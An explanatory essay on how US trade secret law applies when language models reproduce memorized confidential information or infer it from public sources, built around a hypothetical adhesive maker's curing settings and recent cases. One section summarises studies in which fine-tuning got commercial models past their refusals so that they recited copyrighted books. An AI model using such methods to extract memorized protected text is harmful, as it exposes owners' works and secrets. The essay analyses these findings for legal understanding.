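# How trade secret law treats confidential information that AI models reproduce from memory or work out for themselves

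## What trade secret law protects and how a model comes to state a secret

A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The formula for Coca-Cola is the standard example, though customer lists, source code, prices and manufacturing settings are more typical. The owner has a claim against someone who gets the information wrongfully, or who passes it on or uses it in breach of a confidence, but not against someone who finds out the same thing honestly.

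Large language models, the AI systems that write text in answer to a question, make it harder to tell whether a secret was copied or worked out independently. A model may state a company's confidential fact because a document containing it was in the training data. It may also derive the fact from public sources, as a good engineer would. The model's answer can be the same in either case. Legislators and judges developed the rules with employees, spies and rival engineers in mind, who can testify about how they learned something.

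Trade secret law in the United States comes mainly from two acts. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA) is a model law from 1979, amended in 1985, that nearly all states have adopted in some form. New York still relies on judge-made common law, and the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* (2023) counts North Carolina as a second exception, though its statute is similar to the UTSA. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 added a federal civil claim to the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a criminal statute. The federal claim requires a connection to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The DTSA leaves state remedies in place under 18 U.S.C. § 1838. The US chapter of Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), written by Kirkland & Ellis lawyers, explains that an owner can therefore bring federal and state claims at once.

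The two statutes define their main terms in nearly the same words. The UTSA's drafters also attached official comments, which explain much that Congress left unexplained. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes these comments with the UTSA's text.

### What counts as a trade secret

The federal definition, in subsection (3) of the United States Code's *Sec. 1839* (2021), covers all kinds of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information, tangible or intangible, however the owner stores it. The law therefore protects the information itself rather than any document, so a temperature setting is the same secret in a memo, a technician's memory or a chatbot's paraphrase. Even failures can qualify. The UTSA's drafters give the example of long and expensive research proving that a process does not work, which would be useful to a competitor.

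*What Is Ready Ascertainability?* (Graves, 2025) divides the rest of the definition into four requirements. The owner must have taken reasonable security measures. The information must have some value to competitors that comes from its secrecy, and it must not be generally known or readily ascertainable.

The security requirement is fairly easy to meet. The UTSA's drafters mention telling employees that the information is secret, limiting it to those who need it and controlling access to the plant. They add that courts do not demand extreme or unduly expensive precautions. The value requirement is also easy to meet. Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, cites the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, an influential summary of the case law, which requires only an advantage that is more than trivial. But the advantage has to come from others not knowing the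 information, so a process that every firm in the trade already uses does not qualify, however valuable it is.

The two remaining requirements matter most for AI, and courts often blur them. On Graves's reading, information is generally known when one public source gives all of it, or when the field already knows it as a unit. It is readily ascertainable when someone could easily collect it from several public sources, and people in the field would reasonably recognise that those sources together disclose it. The relevant people are those who could profit from the information. In 2016 Congress changed the federal text to refer to another person who can obtain economic value from the information, rather than to "the public". In the UTSA drafters' example, a method of casting metal that all foundries know is not a secret, even if nobody outside a foundry has heard of it.

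A lot depends on what "easily" means. The drafters treat information in trade journals and reference books as readily ascertainable, but they accept that long and expensive reverse engineering can give the person who does it a trade secret in the result. Graves argues that judges have mostly confined the requirement that a secret not be readily ascertainable to disputes over small firms' customer lists and have overlooked it in complex technical cases. California left the requirement out of its statutory definition. Another large problem is deciding how much effort counts as easy once software does the reading.

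### Misappropriation and improper means

An owner must also prove misappropriation, which under section 1839(5) means wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using the secret. Acquiring it is wrongful if the person knows or has reason to know that it came by improper means. "Reason to know" holds people to what the facts available to them should have told them. Disclosing or using a secret without consent is wrongful in any of these situations:

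- The person used improper means to learn it.
- The person knew or had reason to know, at the time of the disclosure or use, that the knowledge had a tainted source: someone who used improper means, someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy, or circumstances that put the person under such a duty.
- The person learned it by accident or mistake, and knew or had reason to know both this and that it was a trade secret before materially changing position, for example by building a factory around it.

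Liability depends on what a person did and knew. The UTSA's drafters defined "person" to include human beings, companies, governments and other legal or commercial entities. A model is none of these, so liability cannot rest on what "the AI knew". The possible defendants are the developer that trained the model, the deployer that offers it in a product and the user who prompts it, and each may have known different things. State law can also change the result. Chambers points out that in New York, acquiring a secret without using it may not support a claim.

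The improper means listed in section 1839(6) are theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage by electronic or other means, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. The section expressly excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful means of acquisition. Reverse engineering means working backwards from a lawfully obtained product to find out how its maker produced it. Independent derivation means arriving at the same information by one's own work, without using the owner's secret. The UTSA's text has no such exclusion, but its comments treat much the same methods as proper and add reading published literature and observing an item on public display.

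The list of improper means is not exhaustive. The comments cite a case in which flying over a half-built chemical plant was improper, although the flight was otherwise lawful. So the defence that information was technically accessible is weaker than it sounds.

### How the right differs from patent and copyright

*Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.*, a 1974 US Supreme Court decision, is a real case that resembles the adhesive example below. In 1949, Harshaw Chemical began research on synthetic crystals for detecting radiation, when it could grow one less than two inches across. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which no one else had done. Some of its employees, who had signed confidentiality agreements, then left and formed or joined a competitor, Bicron. Bicron started in August 1969 and had its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970. The trial court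 barred the former employees from disclosing or using 20 of the 40 secrets that Harshaw claimed, until those secrets became public or the defendants got them from a source entitled to pass them on.

The Supreme Court held that federal patent law did not displace the Ohio trade secret law behind that order. Chief Justice Burger wrote that trade secret law "does not offer protection against discovery by fair and honest means". If Bicron's founders had never worked at Harshaw and had developed the same process themselves, Harshaw would have had no claim against them, even if the two processes were identical. A patent would have stopped them, because patents also cover independent invention. In exchange, the patent holder must publish the invention and loses the monopoly after about 20 years, while a trade secret can last as long as it stays secret. Two firms that independently develop the same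 secret can each sue someone who steals it from them, but they can't sue each other for having developed it.

Copyright also differs in that it covers original expression and never the underlying facts, however much labour went into collecting them. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a publisher that had used a telephone company's listings without permission. The copying was plain, because 1,309 listings in the publisher's directory were identical to the telephone company's, including four fictitious entries that the company had planted to catch copying.

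Trade secret law can protect a bare fact, so an owner can lose a secret when a model states a single number, even in a sentence unlike anything the owner wrote. A copyright plaintiff, by contrast, needs output that resembles protected text. This difference matters when reading the research on what models retain, because lawyers now discuss much of it in terms of copyright. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending suits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright.

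### How a secret reaches an output

A language model is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, often billions of them, are called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how training sets these weights, which start out random. The model receives a passage of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The training software compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a model that can continue almost any passage. The text a user supplies is the prompt, the text the model returns is the output, and running the model to produce it is generation. Many systems choose partly at random among the most probable tokens, so the same prompt can produce different outputs.

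The weights hold statistical relationships, as Lemley and Cooper put it, rather than filed copies of documents. For some passages, these relationships are strong enough that the model can reproduce the text. They call this property of the model "memorization" and the appearance of the text in an output "extraction". The Copyright Office reasons, in the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, that if a model can produce a close copy of its training text when that text isn't in the prompt, the text must exist in the weights in some form. This reasoning is convincing for a page of a novel but much less so for three numbers, which a model might also work out for itself.

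A secret can reach a model's output most directly through its training text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the technical literature, includes proprietary content among the material that memorization can expose. How often training data contains live trade secrets is disputed. Bush (2025), in *Gen AI*, an article for the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, argues that it seldom does, because developers draw largely on public sources and information openly published there has usually stopped being secret. That seems right in general, but Bush allows for exceptions and cites a case in which brief postings on Korean and Japanese websites did not end secrecy. A leaked memo on an obscure site could also still be secret.

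A model can learn a secret from user input, but only if the provider trains on what users type, so the risk depends largely on the terms of service. For example, an employee pastes a confidential specification into an outside chatbot, the provider trains a later model on that conversation, and the model reproduces the specification in response to a stranger's prompt. A committee of the International Trademark Association warns in *Trade Secret Confidentiality Using Artificial Intelligence and AI Tools* (2025) that restricting such tools may lead engineers to use them on their own, at greater risk.

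A model can also state a secret that appears in its prompt, even if its weights contain nothing about it. Many products search a database or the web and add the documents they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny* describes this method as needing separate consideration from training. In these cases, the legal dispute is about who made the document available to the system and whether they had any right to do so.

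A model can infer a trade secret without access to any confidential document. Sprankling expects AI systems to assemble secrets from references scattered across published sources, which would take a person substantial time and money. Bush doubts that such outputs matter much, because a user who asks for the Coca-Cola recipe cannot confirm that the answer is correct. That may be true for a soft drink, but in industrial settings a competitor with a laboratory can test the answer.

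### The adhesive maker

Suppose that an adhesive maker has discovered that its product bonds best after a cure at 184 °C for 11 minutes with 0.7% of a particular additive. The company keeps these settings in a restricted file, its staff sign confidentiality agreements, and its competitors, who do not know the settings, sell a weaker product. An engineer at one of those competitors asks a model how to cure an adhesive of this type, and the model's output gives all three figures. There are three ways this could have come about:

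- Case A: a leaked memo stating the settings was in the training data.
- Case B: no document in the training data states them, but an expired patent, a supplier's datasheet and published chemistry together allow the model to derive them.
- Case C: the memo was in the training data, and the public sources would also have been enough.

The engineer sees the same answer in all three cases. A chemist who did what the model does in case B would be safe, since the law permits independent derivation. The information in an expired patent is also no longer protected, as the US Patent and Trademark Office explains in *Trade secrets*. Case A looks more like passing on a leaked document, though nobody at the developer may have known the memo was there. In case C, the model could have reached the answer lawfully, but that does not prove it did.

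A court would work through four questions. The first is whether the settings are still secret, given that a memo has leaked or that public sources point to them. If they are not, the owner has no secret left to protect, though it may still have a claim for earlier wrongdoing. The second is how the defendant obtained the settings and whether it used improper means. The third is what that defendant knew or had reason to know, and when, and the answer may differ between the developer and the engineer. The fourth is what the court can order. The USPTO lists damages, orders to stop the misappropriation or protect the secret from exposure and, in extraordinary circumstances, seizure. Under the UTSA, a defendant can have an injunction lifted once the secret has ceased to exist, but the judge may keep it in force for a further reasonable period to cancel the head start gained from the misappropriation.

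## How models memorize text and how often they repeat it

### Why training stores some passages

In case A, the leaked memo is one document in an enormous training set, and the model retains most of those documents only approximately. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training data word for word. Whether a model memorizes the memo this way depends mostly on how often the memo appears in the training data.

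Suppose the memo contains the words "cure at 184 °C for 11 minutes". When the training software reaches that line, it adjusts the weights so that "184" becomes slightly more likely after "cure at". Each adjustment is tiny, and documents that give other temperatures change the weights in other directions. But if fifty websites have reposted the memo, fifty adjustments make "184" more likely. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* reviews work by Kandpal and colleagues, who found that the rate at which a model reproduces a passage grows faster than the number of copies, and that models seldom memorize passages with few copies. In another experiment that the survey covers, models produced ten times as much memorized text when researchers left duplicates in the training data as when they removed them.

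Larger models memorize more text, and each tenfold increase in size adds roughly the same amount. They also memorize faster during training. Later adjustments to a model overwrite earlier ones, so it tends to forget a passage that appeared only early in training. Huang and colleagues found that models near the end of training are more prone to memorizing even rare or unusual content. A memo that appears once is therefore more likely to be memorized if it appears late.

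Distinctive wording also makes text easier to memorize. A common phrase such as "the mixture was heated to" has thousands of continuations in the training data, so a model is less likely to reproduce any particular one. An internal project name may have only one continuation, such as the project's curing settings. Memorization is particularly strong for names, web addresses and uncommon phrases, at least in models whose vocabulary is large enough to treat them as single tokens.

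A longer matching prompt works for much the same reason. If the user supplies the opening of a document, each extra word rules out other continuations. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the probability of verbatim reproduction rose by orders of magnitude as sequences lengthened from 50 to 950 tokens. Supplying a document's opening is a common way to test for memorization, but it doesn't fit the adhesive example well, because the competitor's engineer doesn't have the memo and can't type in its first page. The adhesive maker's risk depends on how the model responds to an ordinary question about curing.

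### Memorized text and bare facts

*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) defines memorization for lawyers. A model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. The paper uses "extraction" when a user deliberately gets the model to generate the copy, and "regurgitation" whenever the model generates one, whatever the user intended. Filters and training a model to refuse requests can keep memorized text out of its outputs while leaving the text in its weights.

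The definition works well for newspaper articles and novels but poorly for the adhesive maker's secret, because the secret is three numbers, which are not a substantial portion of a memo.

Nolte and colleagues treat a model's knowledge of facts as a weaker form of verbatim memorization, without which a model could not place the Eiffel Tower in Paris. They also show that a fact is only loosely tied to any one sentence. GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, completed a sentence about the US president's last name with "Trump". After they edited the weights so that the sentence produced a different name, a related prompt still produced the old answer.

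Facts like these appear in a huge number of documents, in many different wordings, while a curing temperature may appear in only one memo. Most research on memorization measures long passages rather than single facts. Its findings are still useful for the adhesive maker, but they don't apply directly.

### Extraction as a probability

Since most systems choose tokens partly at random, it is more useful to ask how often a model states the secret than whether it "knows" it. Let q be the probability that one output contains the secret, for a given prompt and given settings. If the samples are independent, the probability that all n of them miss is (1 − q)^n, so the probability that the secret appears at least once is

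1 − (1 − q)^n

If the probability q that a single sample contains the secret is 1 in 10,000, someone who asks once will almost certainly not see it. The probability that it appears at least once rises to about 9.5% with 1,000 samples, 63% with 10,000 and 95% with 30,000. Hayes and colleagues use this idea to measure memorization. They call a string (n, p)-discoverable if n samples produce it at least once with probability p or more, so the secret here is (10,000, 0.63)-discoverable.

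The value of q depends heavily on length, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct token a 90% chance, it will reproduce a 50-token passage exactly only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50), but a six-token string of settings about 53% of the time (0.9^6). A short fact is therefore easier to reproduce exactly than a page of text, provided the model stored it during training.

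A secret that appears this rarely is also much harder to recognise. Someone who samples 10,000 times at q = 1 in 10,000 gets about one correct answer among thousands of wrong ones, and needs a laboratory or some other source to identify it. If a popular chatbot answers a million questions of this kind, the secret will appear about a hundred times without anyone trying to extract it, but the users who see it will have no particular reason to believe the numbers.

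A low q may not indicate memorization. Suppose any engineer would guess that the cure runs at a whole number of degrees from 150 to 199, for a whole number of minutes from 1 to 20, with between 0.1% and 1.0% of the additive in steps of a tenth. That makes 50 × 20 × 10 = 10,000 combinations, so blind guessing also succeeds 1 time in 10,000. A model that has learned some adhesive chemistry would do better, even if the memo was not in its training data. The relevant measure is how far q exceeds the value it would have had without the memo in the training data, which researchers call counterfactual memorization. They measure it by comparing models trained with and without the text, usually leaving out whole batches of documents at a time because retraining a model for each document would cost too much.

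### Books recovered from commercial models

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors to test three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. As released, these models refuse to recite long passages of copyrighted books. The researchers fine-tuned the models to expand plot summaries into full prose, a task a commercial writing assistant might do. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers then gave the models summaries of books they had left out of the fine-tuning.

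Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's outputs matched about 7% of a book's words on average, and no matching run was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a held-out book, with single runs of more than 460 words. The choice of author for the fine-tuning data made little difference. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors, and fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect.

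Liu and colleagues conclude that the books were already in the weights and that fine-tuning restored access to them. A test of Llama 3.1, which Meta released both before and after training it to follow instructions, supports this. The earlier version reproduced as much as 92% of a book. Instruction training cut the share to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

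The headline percentages are easy to misread, though, because they pool 100 outputs for each excerpt and count every matching run of five words or more. In the tests on unrelated authors, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of fifty or more. The models reproduced a large share of a few books in long passages, but not of the average book. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least fifty words.

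Other groups have recovered books without fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Cooper and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 50 books and found that some of the models had memorized entire books almost verbatim. In 2026, Ahmed and colleagues got around the refusals of closed commercial models and extracted text from them. Both groups had to supply some of the book's own words. Liu and colleagues supplied only descriptions, which is closer to the position of someone who wants a secret but doesn't have the document.

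The fine-tuned models often produced a passage from a different part of the book than the one in the prompt. Such passages made up 39.9% of GPT-4o's matching runs longer than 20 words, and they tended to resemble the prompt in subject. If models reproduce memos in the same way, an engineer who asks about one adhesive could accidentally receive text about another.

### From famous books to an obscure memo

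Tishler (2026) applies these results to trade secrets in *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*, a comment for the law firm Beck Reed Riden. She worries that a company fine-tuning a commercial model on its own files might lead the model to reproduce another company's confidential information, and she sees no reason why the mechanism would not extend to business documents.

The mechanism probably extends to them, but there is good reason to expect a much weaker effect. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.704) between the number of ratings a book had on the readers' website Goodreads and how much of it the models reproduced. Popular books appear all over the web in quotations, reviews and pirated copies. When the researchers searched two large web collections for the longest passages the models had reproduced, about 61% had no exact match. Many matched once the search ignored capitals and punctuation,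 and even among passages of more than 150 words, only about 13% were still missing. Fine-tuning can only bring out what the original training stored, and the evidence about repetition suggests that training seldom stores a passage that appears only once.

Models seldom memorize text that appears only once in their training data, but they can. Researchers use the term k-eidetic memorization for a string that someone can extract although it appears in no more than k training examples, so an extractable memo that appears once would be the case k = 1. Memorization would be more likely if the model were large, the memo came late in training or the product name were unusual. There is even less evidence on how models memorize facts apart from their exact wording. A model might also learn a fact through repetition that a text search would miss, for example if a memo, a slide and an email all give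 the same temperature in different words.

How the secret entered the training data probably matters too. A web page is one of a vast number of documents in the first and longest stage of training. Customer conversations or company files may instead go into fine-tuning, a later stage with a smaller data set. Pappu and colleagues studied models that write code and found that most examples memorized in fine-tuning stayed memorized after the next stage, in which developers adjust a model using human ratings. They found little sign that models memorized the data from the rating stage.

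Memorization also tends to be most likely where the trade secret claim is weakest. If hundreds of websites have copied the memo, a model may well have memorized the settings, but the adhesive maker will struggle to show that they are still secret. The dangerous exception is material that recurs often in a collection the public can't see, such as proprietary code that many employees have pasted into the same chatbot.

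### Whether the weights contain a copy

Developers have long denied that models hold their training data. OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023 that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI that December and showed GPT-4 producing long stretches of its articles, OpenAI replied that such prompting was misuse and not typical of its users. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit, writing that the newspaper might as well sue a toothpick manufacturer, since someone could read that day's lead article off a toothpick with sufficiently clever measuring and translating.

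Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a model, unlike a neutral tool, is better at producing some outputs than others. The toothpick would yield any article equally well, because the person doing the measuring supplies all the information. GPT-4 continued a *Times* article from a prompt that contained only part of it, so the rest must have come from the weights. They conclude that a model that has memorized a work is a "copy" of it in copyright law's sense, though they take no position on whether such copies infringe.

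This seems right about where the information is. Courts have disagreed about the legal meaning of "copy", which is a separate matter.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music collecting society sued over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what the chorus of a named song was, with web search switched off. OpenAI argued that no identifiable set of data inside the model embodied the lyrics. The Munich court rejected this argument on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). It held that lyrics can be physically fixed in a model's parameters even if nobody can point to a separate file, and that comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt was enough to prove memorization. The court also refused OpenAI the German exception for text and data mining, reasoning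 that it covers assembling a training set but not the copies that training leaves in the model (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, 2025). OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss firm MME (2026).

The same court reached a similar result on 31 July 2026 against Suno, a company whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some detail and still count as copies. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that GEMA ran identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and documented the most similar results. The number of attempts matters because an output with a probability of 1 in 100 has about an 83% chance of appearing at least once in 176 attempts. A recognisable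 song is still strong evidence of memorization, since a model that had not been trained on it would be very unlikely to produce it in 176 attempts, but a number would be weak evidence because a model could more easily produce it by chance. The judgment was not final when Simmons & Simmons wrote in August 2026.

The English High Court reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* in November 2025. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. The judge found that the model did not store its training images and had only "learned the statistics of patterns" (quoted in Liu and colleagues). Getty appealed, and the Court of Appeal scheduled the case for 10 November 2026. The English and German decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the English judge found no memorization in that particular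 model, while the Munich judges had evidence of recognisable lyrics and melodies. Liu and colleagues think the English court might well have found a basis for infringement if the evidence had shown copies in the weights.

Data protection authorities are having a similar argument about whether models contain personal data. Nolte and colleagues report that the Hamburg and Danish authorities believe language models contain no personal data, only abstract mathematical representations. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates such authorities across the EU, holds that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

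### Why the answer matters less for trade secrets

In copyright law, a copy in a model's weights can itself be an infringement, even if no user ever prompts the model to reproduce it. The presence of a copy can also determine which country's law applies. According to Liu and colleagues, a British court could hear a claim about a model that is available in Britain and contains copies, but not a claim about copying that took place only during training in the United States.

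Misappropriation doesn't depend on copying in this way. If a developer acquired the leaked memo, that happened when it collected the training data, before any weights existed to hold a copy. If the model gives a competitor the three settings, the competitor learns them whether a court would describe the weights as an archive or as statistics. Proof that the weights contain the memo also wouldn't show that anyone at the developer knew or had reason to know it was there.

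The Munich court's method of proof would also be hard to apply to the adhesive maker's case. PwC's *LG München* notes that the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. "184 °C, 11 minutes, 0.7%" is short and simple, so the adhesive maker could not prove memorization just by comparing the output with the memo.

The copyright question of whether a model's weights are legally a "copy" of the memo comes closest to being relevant when a developer releases the weights for anyone to download. The adhesive maker could then argue that the release itself disclosed the settings, before anyone had asked the model about curing. Answering the copyright question would not settle that argument. It would make more sense to ask how large q is, and whether someone without the memo could pick out the right answer.

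## When a developer is liable for a secret its model memorized

The adhesive maker could prove case A, that the leaked memo was in the training data and the model's answer came from it, and still lose its claim against the developer. Liability usually depends on what the developer knew or had reason to know about where the information came from.

As of December 2026, no court appears to have held a developer liable for a trade secret in a model's output. Foley Hoag's *Litigating Trade Secret Claims Focused on Generative AI*, a survey of AI rulings up to March 2026, lists none. The two best-known trade secret suits against OpenAI, by Elon Musk's xAI and by Apple, are about what employees took or revealed when they changed jobs. Lawyers therefore have to argue about outputs by analogy, mostly from cases about job interviews and software customers.

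### Whether a crawler acquires the memo

Developers gather much of their training text with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find. If a crawler copied the memo from an obscure forum, it is unclear whether the developer "acquired" the settings, because the DTSA does not define the word. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel Corp*, the California appeal judge Rushing (2010) read the word narrowly under the state's version of the UTSA.

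Silvaco sold SmartSpice, a program for simulating electronic circuits. It accused a competitor, Circuit Semantics (CSI), of building stolen Silvaco source code into a rival product, and won a judgment. It then sued CSI's customers, including Intel. Intel had only the executable version of CSI's program, which a computer can run but a person can't usefully read. The appeal court ruled for Intel. It reasoned that acquiring a thing implies conduct aimed at getting it, so someone who passively receives a secret and neither discloses nor uses it has not misappropriated it. The court didn't have to decide exactly how far acquisition extends, because Intel had never possessed the source code.

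Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on *Silvaco* when she dismissed xAI's federal claim against OpenAI on 15 June 2026 (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*). xAI alleged that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, had revealed its training methods for Grok 4 in a presentation during OpenAI's recruitment process. OpenAI had asked him to present a past project. Judge Lin held that this was a routine request, and that even if OpenAI had known it was hearing trade secrets, xAI had described only passive receipt. She wrote that acquisition under the DTSA requires active conduct. xAI cited a Ninth Circuit decision that had defined acquisition as coming into possession or control, but she found that this definition did not rule out a distinction between actively acquiring a secret and passively receiving it.

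A developer that uses a crawler is in some ways more active than an interviewer. The developer writes or hires the program, decides where it may go, and pays to store and filter what the program collects. The adhesive maker would argue that a company trying to copy as much of the web as possible aims its conduct at every page it copies. The developer would reply that the conduct described in Rushing must be aimed at the secret, and that it used its crawler to collect text in general. On that view, the developer acquired the memo without seeking it, much as a dealer who buys a million second-hand books in bulk might acquire a private letter left inside one of them.

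The adhesive maker seems to have the better argument here, because nobody handed the developer anything. But winning that argument would rarely be enough to establish liability. The developer must also have had reason to know that someone used improper means to get the memo, and when a crawler copies a page, nobody at the developer has looked at it. If the developer instead downloaded a collection that its staff knew came from a hack, it both sought the material and had reason to know where it came from.

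Apple (2026) filed its complaint less than a month after xAI's dismissal and alleges much more active conduct. According to Apple, former engineer Chang Liu kept his work laptop, exploited a login bug and downloaded dozens of confidential hardware files while working for OpenAI. Apple also alleges that Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, told job candidates still employed at Apple to bring actual parts to their interviews. It says OpenAI got one of Apple's suppliers to carry out a secret metal-finishing technique by misleading it into thinking Apple had agreed.

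OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It replies in *Apple is getting this wrong* that Apple employees had asked Liu to help them find information, and that Apple commonly fails to cut off departing employees' access. OpenAI voluntarily agreed not to use the alleged secrets during the case, according to Mendes's *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* (2026). At a hearing on 14 October 2026, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against their use, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less receptive to Apple's request for a forensic inspection of all devices and repositories containing its secrets. OpenAI's motion to dismiss the suit was still pending.

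The adhesive maker's equivalent of Apple's allegations would be an email from the developer's data team asking a contractor for manufacturers' internal process files. The adhesive maker is unlikely to have such an email before it sues, and suing in the hope of finding one is risky. Judge Lin refused to let xAI amend its complaint again with evidence from other litigation. OpenAI then asked for $1,041,859.90 in legal fees, arguing that xAI had brought its claim in bad faith, as Tishler recounts in a commentary on Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

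### Whether outputs disclose and training uses the secret

Disclosure is easier to establish than acquisition. When the engineer asks about curing and the developer's servers send back the three settings, the developer has passed them to someone who didn't have them. The developer didn't intend to disclose them, but the statute doesn't require that intent. Liability depends on what the discloser knew about the secret's source.

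A developer could still argue that a rare output doesn't communicate the secret to anyone. Rushing describes a trade secret as information that tends to communicate a fact to another person. A model's answers plainly do that if half of them give the right settings, but they hardly do if only one in 10,000 does and the engineer can't tell it from the rest. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that publishes its model's weights.

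It is harder to say whether training itself is a use of the secret. Rushing compared Intel to someone who eats a pie. The baker uses the recipe, but the person eating the pie does not, even if they have heard that the baker stole the recipe. In this comparison, source code is the recipe and the executable program is the pie, so running the program does not use the source code.

The argument that training counts as use of the secret is weak for a general model. In its favor, the developer feeds the memo directly into the process that makes its product, and the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition treats almost any exploitation that enriches the defendant or injures the owner as use. But the secret is how to cure an adhesive, and the developer has not cured any. It used the memo as a sample of English prose, and one document among billions adds nothing measurable to the model's value.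 The argument is much stronger against a company that builds a model for industrial chemists and picks the memo because it contains process settings. Selling answers that contain the settings also fits the idea of use better than training does.

Misappropriation is also hard to prove. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, Tishler asks how xAI could ever have shown that a particular stolen file or method shaped anything inside a leading AI model. Judge Lin had already held, when she dismissed an earlier version of the complaint in February 2026, that merely possessing a secret isn't misappropriation. The adhesive maker is better placed than xAI in this one respect, because it can test a model that repeatedly gives three unusual numbers, while a training method may leave no visible trace in a finished model.

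### What the developer must have known

Rushing separates two kinds of knowledge that courts had treated as one. The first is knowledge of the secret itself, which means having the information available to study, disclose or exploit, even without understanding it. The second is awareness of how the information was obtained. Intel lacked the first kind because it never had the source code. A developer that stores the memo in its training files probably has the first kind, even if no employee has ever opened the file. The dispute in case A would therefore be about whether the developer was aware of how the memo was obtained.

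Section 1839(5)(B) of the United States Code covers disclosure and use in three parts. Part (i) applies to a defendant that itself used improper means to learn the secret. It does not separately require that the defendant knew the means were improper, presumably because people who steal know they are stealing. In case A, the wrongdoer is whoever leaked the memo, so part (i) would apply only if the developer itself collected the memo improperly, which a later section discusses.

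Part (ii) covers secrets that came from a tainted source, and it has three branches:

- **A thief.** This branch fits if a hacker took the memo and posted it.
- **Circumstances that create a duty of secrecy.** This branch fits a provider that promises a business customer confidentiality and then trains on its files. OpenAI's enterprise terms contained such a promise in October 2025 and its ordinary terms did not, according to Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025).
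- **Someone who owed the owner a duty.** This branch fits if the leaker was a technician who had signed a confidentiality agreement.

Under all three branches, liability depends on what the developer knew or had reason to know at the time of the disclosure or use, so a developer that copied the memo innocently can become liable for a later output.

"Reason to know" covers more than actual knowledge. Rushing quotes the Restatement's comment that a person is liable if a reasonable person in the same position would have inferred that they wrongfully held another's secret. Some courts go further and ask whether a reasonable person would have made enquiries. But the xAI decision shows how much a judge may demand. The first page of Li's slide deck said "confidential material", and xAI argued that this should have alerted the OpenAI engineers who interviewed him. Judge Lin said she would have to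 assume three things: that Li showed the page or read the label aloud, that the engineers took "confidential" to refer to xAI's information and not to the recruitment process, which Li had promised OpenAI to keep confidential, and that they realised the information was a trade secret and not just sensitive. Each assumption had an innocent alternative, and xAI had offered no facts to rule it out.

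She contrasted this with *Genentech v. JHL Biotech* (2019), where the defendant allegedly received a report that carried Genentech's name and the words "Internal Only", along with an instruction not to show it to others.

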